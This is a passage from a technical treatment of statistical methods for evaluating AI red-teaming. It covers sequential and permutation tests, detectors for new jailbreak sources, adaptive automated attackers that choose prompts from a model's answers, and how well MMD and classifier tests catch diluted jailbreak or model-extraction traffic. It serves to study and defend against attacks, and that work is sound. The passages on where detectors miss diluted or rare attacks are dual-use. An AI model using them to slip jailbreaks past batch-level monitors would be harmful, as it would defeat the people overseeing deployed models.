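Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results at any time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Many of them use a test martingale, which *Conformal testing* (2021) describes as the capital of a gambler trying to discredit the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and places bets that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The capital at each step is therefore an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

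An evaluator can compare a red team with traffic by betting on one pair of prompts each day. The evaluator takes a new red-team prompt and a message from that day's traffic and hides which is which. A classifier trained on earlier pairs guesses, and the evaluator stakes 40% of the capital on the guess at even odds. If the two prompts are exchangeable given everything that came before, the guess is right half the time and the bet is fair. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, the capital typically reaches 20 times its starting value after around 36 pairs. The bet stays fair when traffic changes, as long as the red-team prompts change in the same way. Repeated templates can make it unfair because the classifier may recognize a new variant of a template it has already seen, so the evaluator should use each template and each user only once.

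Testing whether a single stream is exchangeable is harder. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that a gambler betting on the full data can never increase their capital if the bets are fair or unfavorable under every exchangeable distribution. This is because any outcome a bet pays on is very likely under some exchangeable distribution. One way around this is to use an e-process, which need not be a martingale itself, as *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) explains. For each exchangeable distribution, it only has to stay at or below some test martingale, so the 1/α threshold is still valid.

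The other way is to bet using less information. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews methods based on conformal p-values. Each new prompt gets a score for how unusual it is, and its p-value is the fraction of prompts so far, including itself, that score at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler sees only the p-values and bets that small ones will be too common. For example, the gambler can multiply the capital at each step by 1/(2√p), whose average is 1 when p is uniform. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so two in a row turn 1 into 25 and raise the alarm. An evaluator could start the stream with the red-team prompts in random order and continue with traffic as it arrives.

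Clusters break this guarantee as well. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested a monitor of this kind on errors from forecasting models. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive outcomes shared 95 of their 96 values. In simulations with nothing to detect, the capital reached the 5% alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the outcomes were independent, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed. One user sending 50 similar prompts in a row could cause the same kind of false alarm.

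### Detecting new sources of jailbreaks

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied conformal p-values to streams of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to produce harmful answers. Their null hypothesis is that the current prompts come from one of several known attack methods, so a switch from one known method to another should not raise an alarm. For each prompt, they use the numbers the model computes internally before it answers to calculate a separate p-value against each known method. The detector rejects the null hypothesis only if no known method explains the recent prompts.

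The experiments covered 11 attack methods and four models, and each of the 330 configurations held out one method as unseen. Qian and colleagues compared two detectors, Persist-3 and SR-DKW. Persist-3 averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and requires three high averages in a row, while SR-DKW accumulates evidence over the whole stream. The researchers set the thresholds using only known methods, then ran both detectors on streams of 1,000 prompts in which any switch came halfway through.

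Neither detector raised an alarm on any of the 1,835 streams from a single known method. When the stream switched between known methods, Persist-3 raised an alarm 0.6% of the time and SR-DKW 0.3%. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method, and SR-DKW detected 64.8%. Detection was much less likely when the unseen method resembled a known one. The zero false alarms are weaker evidence than they would be from 1,835 independent trials, because the same prompts can appear in many streams.

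These measured error rates are also not guaranteed to hold for streams of every length. The detectors compare every new prompt with the same fixed calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually typical prompts, all later prompts will look slightly too strange, and the error can build up. In a follow-up with thresholds held fixed, SR-DKW's false-alarm rate rose from zero on streams of 40 prompts to 3.5% on streams of 200 and 14.8% on streams of 1,000, while Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. The theory behind Persist-3 also assumes that prompts are independent between switches, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the detector and chooses the next prompt accordingly.

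## Prompts from attackers who adapt to the model's answers

An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a program, reads the model's answers before choosing the next prompt. Like template variants written from the same draft, the attacker's prompts depend on each other, but they also depend on the model under test.

### How the target model shapes a campaign

Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the prompts in a campaign and R₁, …, Rₘ the model's answers. Before prompt t, the attacker has seen the history Hₜ₋₁ = (X₁, R₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁). The attacker's choice rule c(x | Hₜ₋₁) is the probability of sending prompt x after that history, and M(r | x, Hₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model then gives answer r. The probability of the whole campaign is

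∏ₜ c(Xₜ | Hₜ₋₁) × M(Rₜ | Xₜ, Hₜ₋₁).

*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes adaptive experiments in the same way, with treatments instead of prompts and outcomes instead of answers. If c ignores the history, summing over all possible answers removes M, and the prompts are independent. Otherwise, the distribution of the prompts usually still depends on M, so the same attacker will send different prompts to a different model.

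A rule from medical trials shows how large the difference can be. Under the play-the-winner rule, which Marvin Zelen proposed in 1969, the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure (Zhang, 2014, *Response-adaptive randomization*). Suppose an attacker applies this rule to two topics, medicine and law, choosing the first by coin toss and counting a harmful answer as a success. All ten prompts in a campaign are on the same topic if the model always answers harmfully, but the topics alternate if it never does.

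Automated red teams use less rigid rules. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research that tests models on 12 categories of risk. The system often uses Thompson sampling to choose which category to test next. For each category, it draws a random number from Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where n is the number of tests so far in that category and f is the number of failures they found. It then tests the category with the largest number. Categories with high failure rates tend to get large numbers, but a category with few tests can still win because its number varies more. A language model then writes the prompt.

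With only two topics and this rule alone, the target already affects the second prompt:

| Target model | Second prompt is on medicine | First two prompts share a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on everything | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Fails on nothing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fails only on medicine | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If half of traffic is about medicine, the attacker's second prompt in the last row does not match traffic, so a test that rejects is correct. In the first two rows, each prompt matches traffic on its own, but the two prompts in a pair are not independent.

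The judge that decides what counts as a failure also influences later prompts, because its verdicts steer what the attacker writes next. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write prompts for Kimi K2.6. The measured failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Differences in the judges' strictness may explain some of this gap, but when seven judges scored answers to a fixed set of prompts, the failure rates they measured ranged only from 0% to 5.5%.

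Attackers sometimes adapt their prompts to a model other than the one being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target model, from transfer attacks, developed on a different one. If a company replays an old campaign against a new model, the prompts don't respond to the new model's answers, but they still depend on each other through the old model's answers.

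### Two topics in a Pólya urn

Suppose traffic consists of independent prompts, half about medicine and half about law, and the target fails on every prompt. After *a* prompts on medicine and *b* on law, an attacker using Thompson sampling chooses medicine next with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). The choices follow a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for each topic. After each draw, we return the ball along with another of the same topic, so each use of a topic makes it more likely to come up again.

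By symmetry, every prompt has probability 1/2 of being on medicine, as in traffic. The campaign is also exchangeable within itself, as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* proves in a few lines. Consider a sequence of m prompts, k of them on medicine. Whatever their order, the medicine prompts contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, k and the law prompts contribute 1, 2, …, m − k. The denominators are always 2, 3, …, m + 1. The probability of the sequence is therefore

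k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!,

which depends on k but not on the order.

The pooled campaign and traffic prompts are not exchangeable. If we list two campaign prompts followed by two traffic prompts, the pattern medicine, medicine, law, law has probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Swapping the middle two prompts gives medicine, law, medicine, law, which has probability 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24.

Suppose an evaluator compares ten campaign prompts with ten traffic prompts using Fisher's exact test, which is the permutation test for the number of prompts on medicine. The test treats every split of the twenty prompts into two groups of ten as equally likely. Its two-sided p-value is the total probability of all counts that are no more likely than the observed one. A campaign of m prompts has m!/(k!(m − k)!) possible sequences with k prompts on medicine, so in a campaign of ten, every count from 0 to 10 has probability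 1/11. The count in traffic follows a binomial distribution.

| Traffic prompts on medicine | Probability | Campaign counts that lead to rejection at 5% | Probability of such a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,024 | 5 to 10 | 6/11 |
| 1 | 10/1,024 | 7 to 10 | 4/11 |
| 2 | 45/1,024 | 8 to 10 | 3/11 |
| 3 | 120/1,024 | 9 or 10 | 2/11 |
| 4 | 210/1,024 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 252/1,024 | 0 or 10 | 2/11 |

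The cases with 6 to 10 traffic prompts on medicine mirror those with 4 to 0. Multiplying the two probabilities in each row and adding the products for all cases gives 1,766/11,264, so the test rejects 15.7% of the time. If the red-team prompts were independent as well, it would reject 1.3% of the time, well below 5% because the counts can take so few values.

The rejection rate depends on how often the target model fails. If the model never fails, the Thompson sampling attacker prefers whichever topic it has used less. This makes the topic counts more even than chance would, and the test rejects only 0.3% of the time. If the model always fails, a play-the-winner attacker uses the same topic for all ten prompts, and the test rejects 62% of the time, much more often than with Thompson sampling.

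Longer campaigns make the problem worse. With 100 prompts on each side, the test rejects the urn campaign about 71% of the time, and with 1,000 about 91%. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that the share of draws of one color converges to a random limit. Starting with one ball of each color, that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Given the limit, the draws are independent, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls "a concrete de Finetti mixture". The campaign therefore behaves as if the attacker had picked a random preference between the topics at the start and kept it. That preference is almost never exactly 50%, and more prompts make the difference easier to detect.

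This also means an evaluator with a single urn campaign can't tell from its topics whether the attacker was adapting or had a fixed preference. Under most adaptive rules, even the prompts within a single campaign aren't exchangeable. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the urn's exchangeability as apparently "a stroke of luck".

### Shuffling whole campaigns

As with other clusters, the solution is to treat each campaign as a single observation. Kaur likewise counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last answer, as one trial. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. CART stores its results and can resume an interrupted run, so a run paused and continued the next day is still the same campaign, and the evaluator has to clear CART's memory before starting a new one.

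An evaluator can then shuffle whole campaigns with whole sessions from deployment traffic. With one campaign and 19 sessions, the p-value can't be below 1/20. Reaching 1% would take 99 sessions. A second independent campaign lowers this minimum more than extra traffic does. Two campaigns and five sessions can be split in 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. With two campaigns and 13 sessions, it is 1/105.

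The sessions have to have the same distribution as the campaigns if the hypothesis of a match is true. Cutting traffic into blocks of ten unrelated prompts doesn't work. Suppose an evaluator compares one urn campaign with 19 such blocks, and T is how far the number of medicine prompts in a campaign or block is from five. The campaign has a larger T than every block about 32% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects far too often if the evaluator only wants to know whether individual prompts match.

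Real sessions are a better comparison because users adapt too. They ask follow-up questions, rephrase a request after a refusal and drop a subject when they have what they need. Shuffling whole sessions preserves these patterns. But the attackers' and users' sessions should come from the same version of the model, with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and access to earlier answers. They should also have the same length and reason for ending. If an attacker stops at the first harmful answer and users don't, the test can reject because of the stopping rule alone.

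Length is probably the hardest condition to meet. CART's experiments used 1,000 or 3,200 rounds per run, and very few users would send that many messages in one session. An evaluator could keep the first five prompts of each campaign and of each session that has at least five. The conclusion would then apply only to the openings of sessions with at least five prompts.

An evaluator who cares only about individual prompts can draw one at random from each independent campaign and each user, but 20 campaigns of 100 prompts would then supply only 20 prompts for the test.

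### Reweighting a campaign with a known choice rule

If the evaluator knows the attacker's choice rule, some tests can use every prompt in a single campaign. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, developed such tests for experiments in which an algorithm picks each action based on earlier results. In a red-team campaign, the actions are prompts and the results are answers. The test works as follows:

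1. Call the observed campaign D₀, and generate altered copies D₁, …, D_B from a distribution q(· | D₀), for example by reordering the prompts together with their answers.
2. For each version Dᵢ, multiply the probabilities with which the attacker would have made its choices, given the answers in that version. Call this product f̂(Dᵢ).
3. Give each version a weight wᵢ proportional to f̂(Dᵢ) × ∏ q(Dₖ | Dᵢ), where the product runs over all the other versions, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
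4. For a statistic S, calculate p = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{S(Dᵢ) ≥ S(D₀)}, where i runs from 0 to B.

If the copies are uniformly random reorderings, the q terms cancel, and each weight is proportional to f̂ alone.

The p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, f̂(Dᵢ) is proportional to the true probability of the whole version, including the model's answers. By Bayes' theorem, wᵢ is then the probability that Dᵢ was the observed campaign, given the list of versions but not which one was real. Validity then follows from Harrison's inequality, as it did for unequally weighted permutations.

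Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model became safer during a campaign, perhaps because the company updated it. The null hypothesis is that the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt stayed the same. The attacker uses Thompson sampling on two topics and sends each prompt in a new conversation. The first two prompts, on medicine, get harmful answers, and the third, on law, gets a safe one. S is the position of the safe answer.

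| Order | Product of choice probabilities | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (harmful), medicine (harmful), law (safe) | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Medicine (harmful), law (safe), medicine (harmful) | 1/2 × 1/3 × 5/6 = 5/36 | 5/18 |
| Law (safe), medicine (harmful), medicine (harmful) | 1/2 × 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/18 | 5/9 |

The weights lower the p-value from 1/3 to 1/6, because an attacker who has just found two failures on medicine is unlikely to switch to law. If the safe answer had come first and the evaluator suspected that the model had become less safe, the correct p-value would be 5/9 instead of 1/3.

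Nair and Janson's method can also test whether answers depend on one feature of a prompt when the others are fixed. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a prompt's language affects the failure rate for a given topic. The evaluator would then make copies of the data that keep the topics and answers but draw new languages according to the attacker's rule.

All these hypotheses concern a model's answers to prompts, not where the prompts came from. The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows how the attacker chooses prompts, so it can't test whether those choices resemble users' choices. It could still show that a model's failure rate really differs between two topics or has changed over time, which would help predict failures in deployment.

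The choice rule doesn't have to be random. Earlier methods kept the answers fixed and reran the algorithm to get new actions. With a deterministic algorithm, this always gives the same actions, so the test has no power. Nair and Janson's test can also reorder the steps if the answers follow the same rule throughout, and it gives zero weight to orders the algorithm could never have produced. In nearly all their simulations, the test took at most a few minutes for 100 steps.

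Reordering single prompts is valid only if each answer depends on the current prompt alone. That condition fails when the attacker sends several prompts in one conversation. In that case, the evaluator can treat each conversation as one step, with all its prompts as a single action and all its answers as a single response.

### Which red teams have a known choice rule

A program that uses Thompson sampling to choose a topic and then picks a prompt at random from a fixed list would meet the requirement, because anyone with its records could work out the probability of every choice. CART's selection of categories is similar, since Zhang and colleagues published the rule and its settings. For example, after an initial pass through the categories, the program follows up on weaknesses with probability 0.55, except on every fourth test, which starts from a stored case when one is available.

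But CART's prompts come from a language model whose input also includes recent tests in the chosen category, with parts of the answers. The evaluator therefore needs the probability of the exact text. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole prompt. A company that runs its own attacker model could record these probabilities and the model's full input at every step. It would also need to calculate the probabilities given the altered histories. Someone who receives only the finished text from another company's model can't do this.

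With CART, the same category can produce a different prompt after a different history. If the category is treated as the attacker's choice and everything after it as part of the target's response, the response depends on the history as well as on the category. The test for changes over time does not allow that dependence on history.

Nobody knows how likely a human attacker was to write a particular prompt, let alone how likely they would have been to write it after a different answer. A tester could draft two prompts at each step and let a computer pick one with equal probability, but the probability of writing those two drafts would still be unknown. Testers also remember earlier campaigns and talk to colleagues, so even independent restarts are hard to arrange. Giving each campaign to a different person who hasn't seen the others' results is probably the best option.

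### What known feedback makes possible

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that conformal prediction, which they describe as an inverted permutation test, does not strictly require exchangeability. If we can calculate the relative probability of each ordering of the data, we can weight the orderings accordingly. This calculation is manageable under weighted exchangeability, for example.

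In the urn example, suppose eight of ten campaign prompts and two of ten traffic prompts are about medicine. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.023. But we know that every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely in the campaign, and that half of traffic is about medicine. Given ten medicine prompts in the pool, the probability that k of them are in the campaign is therefore the number of ways to choose 10 − k of the ten traffic prompts, divided by 1,024. The two-sided p-value is 112/1,024, or about 0.11, so the evidence against a match is much weaker than under Fisher's test. This calculation uses both the attacker's rule and the share of medicine in traffic. If that share is unknown, the p-value can't be calculated this way, because the share doesn't cancel.

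Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) worked out the case with one round of feedback in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. They considered scientists who measure a batch of proteins, train a model on the results and use it to design a new protein. A red team does something similar if it scores a model's answers to a batch of independent prompts, learns which prompts tend to cause harm and uses that knowledge to choose the next one. The method gives a conformal range for the new prompt's score that is valid at any sample size.

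The method weights each earlier prompt by a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the red team would have chosen that prompt if it had learned from all the others, including the new one. The denominator is the probability of drawing the prompt in the first batch. The guarantee is exact only if both distributions are known and the selection rule cannot choose a prompt that the first batch could never have contained. A red team looking for unusual prompts could easily break the second condition.

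Prinster and colleagues extended this to several rounds, but the amount of computation grows very quickly. With 32 initial observations and ten rounds of feedback, computing the exact weights would involve about 33 × 34 × … × 42, or 5 × 10¹⁵, orderings. They therefore keep only the last few rounds. Keeping three reduces the count to 40 × 41 × 42 = 68,880. In experiments on protein design, ranges that used the last three or four rounds contained the true value at least as often as intended over all ten rounds, while ranges that allowed for one round of feedback or none did not. However, the proof covers only the exact weights. As with Nair and Janson's tests, the result concerns the answers to prompts, not whether the prompts match traffic.

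### Editing prompts until the test passes

An evaluator can also create feedback by revising prompts in response to the permutation test itself. Suppose a company wants to show that its red-team prompts match deployment traffic. It runs the test, gets p = 0.01, rewrites some of the prompts and tries again until p is above 0.05. The final p-value is weak evidence of a match because the company would have kept rewriting prompts if p had still been below 0.05.

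The edited prompts may match one sample of traffic better than they match traffic as a whole. If half of all traffic is about coding, a random sample of 50 prompts might still contain 30 about coding. An employee who edits the red-team set to match that sample will make 60% of its prompts about coding, and a test that compares topic shares between the two will show no difference.

Repeated attempts are misleading even if each one uses new traffic. Suppose a team draws its prompts from an unsuitable source that the test detects with probability 90%. If the team tests each new batch of prompts against a new traffic sample, the probability that at least one of 20 batches passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A report that mentions only the last attempt would then make an unchanged source look improved.

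Experimenters face a similar problem when they assign treatments at random, check whether the groups are balanced and redraw the assignment if they are not. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) explains how to get a p-value that is valid in finite samples by comparing the result only with other random assignments that would have passed the same check. This works because the experimenter sets the rule for redrawing in advance and a computer can repeat it, whereas an employee who rewrites prompts by hand follows no such rule.

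The practical remedy is to test the finished prompts on traffic that wasn't used to edit them. Before anyone starts editing, the company can randomly divide its traffic sample into two parts, keeping all of a user's messages together. Employees can compare their prompts with the first part as often as they like. They then freeze the prompts and run one test on the second part, using a statistic chosen in advance. This works for the same reason as testing a classifier on prompts it wasn't trained on. Fannjiang and colleagues describe a similar way of splitting data. If the test rejects and the employees go back to editing, they need another unused sample.

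Fresh traffic doesn't make the edited prompts independent of each other. If an employee edits a set of ten prompts so that exactly five are about medicine, and half of traffic is too, Fisher's exact test rejects only when all or none of the ten traffic prompts are about medicine, which happens 0.2% of the time. The set would pass just as easily if its five medical prompts were nothing like what users ask. To keep the 5% guarantee without making the test pointless, the company could use the first part of the traffic to improve the procedure that generates the prompts, then have that procedure produce a new, independent set for the final test.

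## What the test can detect in text, and what a non-rejection shows

A permutation test rarely raises a false alarm when the pooled prompts are exchangeable, but it can still miss a real difference. How often it misses one depends on the number of prompts and the statistic. For text, evaluators mostly use category shares, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or classifier accuracy.

### Category shares

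Suppose a reviewer or a program sorts every prompt into one of d categories. Let qₖ be the share of red-team prompts in category k and pₖ the share of traffic prompts. A simple statistic is the sum of squared differences, Σ(qₖ − pₖ)². If the red-team set is 40% malware, 20% medicine and 40% other topics, and the traffic sample is 0%, 10% and 90%, the sum is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.42.

Common categories dominate this sum. A category that makes up 20% of one sample and 25% of the other adds 0.0025, while one that makes up 1% of traffic and is missing from the red-team set adds only 0.0001. A chi-square statistic divides each squared difference by the category's total count, which gives rare categories more influence.

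Neither version detects differences within a category. If 20% of each set is about medicine, the two sets look the same on this category even if the red team asks about lethal doses and users ask about headaches. Finer categories would separate these prompts but leave fewer in each.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD uses the similarity between every pair of prompts instead of categories. A kernel k(a, b) is a function that measures this similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

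k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2λ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the embeddings of the two prompts. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth λ determines what counts as distant.

Let X and X′ be independent red-team prompts, and Y and Y′ independent traffic prompts. Then

MMD²(Q, P) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

If Q = P, two prompts from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, so the result is zero. For m red-team prompts and n traffic prompts, the usual unbiased estimate is

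Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn).

If the similarity k is 1 for two prompts in the same category and 0 otherwise, MMD² equals the sum of squared differences in category shares. Shuffling takes little compute because it changes only the sample labels. With 1,000 prompts on each side, the test calculates about two million similarities once and reuses them for every shuffle.

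Kim notes that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is true of the distributions themselves, but a test on a finite sample can easily miss a difference. With a very large λ, the statistic depends almost entirely on the average embeddings, so the test can fail to distinguish a red-team set that mixes very formal and very casual prompts from user traffic that falls in between. With a very small λ, only near-copies count as similar, so nearly all the similarities are close to zero.

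MMD is also weak at detecting rare differences. If a share π of traffic comes from some other distribution R and the rest matches the red-team prompts, then MMD(Q, P) = π × MMD(Q, R). The squared distance is therefore proportional to π², so at π = 1% it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all traffic came from R.

### Classifier accuracy

A classifier test measures how accurately a trained classifier tells held-out red-team prompts from held-out traffic. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) covers both freezing the classifier before shuffling and retraining it for each shuffle. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) also uses held-out accuracy as its statistic.

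Let A be the set of prompts that the classifier labels "red-team". With equally large held-out groups, its expected accuracy is

1/2 + (Q(A) − P(A))/2.

By definition, Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the total variation distance between Q and P, so a true accuracy of 70% implies a distance of at least 0.4. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might still separate the sets.

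Accuracy is a particularly poor statistic for detecting rare differences. Suppose 1% of traffic is a use that never appears in the red-team set, and the sets are otherwise identical. A classifier that recognizes this use and guesses at random on everything else has an accuracy of 50.25%. A one-sided test based on accuracy would need about 250,000 held-out prompts for an 80% chance of rejecting at the 5% level, while a test that counts only prompts of that use would need about 1,400.

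Estimated probabilities contain more information than predicted labels, because a label must assign even a prompt rated at 50% to one group, which adds noise. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) runs a permutation test on these probabilities and reports more power than many other tests. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) notes that accuracy is discrete, which reduces power in small test sets, and often favors comparing the groups' averages directly.

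### Features that the representation leaves out

A test on embeddings can detect only differences that the embeddings preserve. For example, if the embedding model truncates prompts to their first 512 tokens, the test can't detect attacks that begin later. It also can't detect differences in attached files or earlier messages if the evaluator embeds only the latest message.

A representation can also have the opposite problem and mainly capture something irrelevant. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined two probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt). It measured how well each probe separated two groups of prompts by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The early-layer probe separated harmful from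 harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866. If a test on this probe's scores rejects, the two sets may differ in topic but not in how harmful they are. The mid-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792.

Quite different prompts can score alike on the measures a test uses. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) used measures of how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these measures clearly separated harmful requests from ordinary chat, but their values overlapped substantially for harmful requests and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. A test on these measures could easily miss the difference between a red-team set and traffic from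 a hospital.

### Proven results on power

Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, give a condition under which a permutation test has power of at least 1 − β. If the shuffled values of T average zero, as they do for the unbiased estimate of MMD², the condition is

E[T] ≥ √(2Var(T)/β) + √(2E[V]/(αβ)),

where V is the variance of T over all the shuffles of one pool. The proof takes three steps.

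1. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction α of the shuffled values exceed √(V/α), so the test's cutoff is no higher than that.

2. V varies from pool to pool, but by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2E[V]/β with probability at most β/2. Otherwise the cutoff is at most √(2E[V]/(αβ)).

3. By Chebyshev's inequality again, T falls more than √(2Var(T)/β) below its expected value with probability at most β/2. Under the condition, T therefore reaches the cutoff with probability at least 1 − β.

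For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the condition requires the expected value of T to be at least about 14 times its standard deviation under shuffling plus three times its standard deviation without shuffling. If T were roughly normal with the same standard deviation in both cases, an expected value of about 2.5 standard deviations would be enough. The condition is therefore more useful for working out how power grows with sample size than for choosing a sample size.

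For category shares, the permutation test can detect a difference √Σ(qₖ − pₖ)² once it exceeds a constant times

b^(1/4) × √(1/m + 1/n),

where b is the larger of Σqₖ² and Σpₖ². Apart from the constant, no test can do better. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts in both sets. A huge traffic log doesn't compensate for a small red-team set: with 50 red-team prompts, going from 1,000 traffic prompts to a million reduces the detectable difference by only about 2%.

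The number of categories matters more if we measure the difference by total variation. With n prompts on each side and fewer categories than prompts, the smallest detectable distance is proportional to d^(1/4)/√n, where d is the number of categories. Detecting the same distance with 100 times as many categories therefore takes ten times as many prompts. Kim and colleagues achieve this rate with a permutation test that uses a separate part of the data to give rare categories more weight.

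For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the result depends on the length D of the embeddings. If the difference between the two densities has smoothness s, up to 2, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to

(1/m + 1/n)^(2s/(4s + D)).

With smoothness s = 2, halving the smallest difference the test can reliably detect requires about 5 times as many prompts in one dimension and 23 times as many in ten. In 384 dimensions, a common length for text embeddings, it requires about 3 × 10²⁹ times as many. These figures are for the worst case over all smooth differences, and no test can improve on the rate. Bordino and Berrett prove a similar optimality result for their weighted test. Actual sets of prompts often differ in simpler ways, such as in their average embedding, and then a few hundred prompts may be enough.

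### Experiments with diluted attacks

Recent experiments give a better idea of what these tests detect in real text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, looked for people who copy a hosted model by sending it many queries. Each query looks ordinary, so the detector computes MMD between a window of 1,500 queries and earlier normal queries. It averages Gaussian kernels with bandwidths between half and four times the median distance. Across 14 combinations of attacks and normal queries, it detected:

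| Attackers' share of the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Doubling the attackers' share quadruples MMD², which fits the jump between the first two rows. An alternative method detected 70.5% of windows with a 5% attacker share but raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal windows, compared with 0.3% for MMD.

Liu and colleagues set the cutoff without permutations, at the 95th percentile of MMD between pairs of normal batches, which would suggest a false-alarm rate near 5%. The observed rate was lower, probably because the score of an incoming window is an average over 20 reference batches, so it fluctuates less than the single comparisons used to set the cutoff. Most of the normal queries came from public datasets, such as movie reviews and reading-comprehension questions. Traffic that changes from week to week would probably cause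 more false alarms.

Looking for small regions where the two sets differ can help detect rare differences. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, train a few Gaussian kernels that move toward such regions and narrow during training. In one experiment, they replaced between 2% and 20% of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with lines written by a language model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected nearly every sample with 5% AI-written lines. Its power was at least five times that of the alternatives, which included MMD and nearest-neighbor tests. The kernels also helped locate the suspicious lines, many of which began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that never appears in the poem.

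*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies an adaptive test to a language model's hidden states. It addresses jailbreaks that get past filters because the filters examine one prompt at a time. The test compares a batch of incoming prompts, in which ordinary traffic dilutes the attacks, with an attack-free reference sample. On a dataset called llama3-jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The paper also identifies two groups of jailbreaks, direct requests and requests wrapped in other text, that occupy nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states. The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so finding it in traffic doesn't necessarily indicate an attack.

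Comparing a red-team set with traffic is usually an easier case, because every prompt in the set comes from the red team. Dilution matters when an evaluator instead wants to know whether traffic contains a small group of prompts that the red team has missed.

### Why a large p-value is weak evidence of a match

Suppose 1% of traffic is a use that the red team has never considered. The probability that a random sample of 300 traffic prompts contains no examples of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even if some appear, a one-sided test that counts only this use and compares the sample with 300 red-team prompts needs at least five examples in traffic to reject at the 5% level. The sample contains that many only about 18% of the time, and the evaluator would have to know in advance which use to count. A general test, such as MMD, would probably do worse.

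A 1% difference can matter a great deal for failure rates. Let h(x) again be 1 if the model fails on prompt x and 0 otherwise, and let F be the set of prompts on which it fails. Then E_Q[h] = Q(F) and E_P[h] = P(F). Total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets of prompts, so

|E_Q[h] − E_P[h]| = |Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ TV(Q, P).

If the model's answers are random, h(x) is the probability of a failure. E_Q[h] is then the average of Q(h > t) over t between 0 and 1, and E_P[h] is the same average of P(h > t). Q(h > t) and P(h > t) differ by at most TV(Q, P) at every t, so the bound still holds.

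The bound can also be exact. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of prompts drawn from the red-team distribution, and the traffic distribution differs only in that a probability of 0.01 is moved from prompts the model handles correctly to prompts on which it always fails. The total variation distance is then 0.01, and the failure rate in traffic is 1.1%, 11 times as high.
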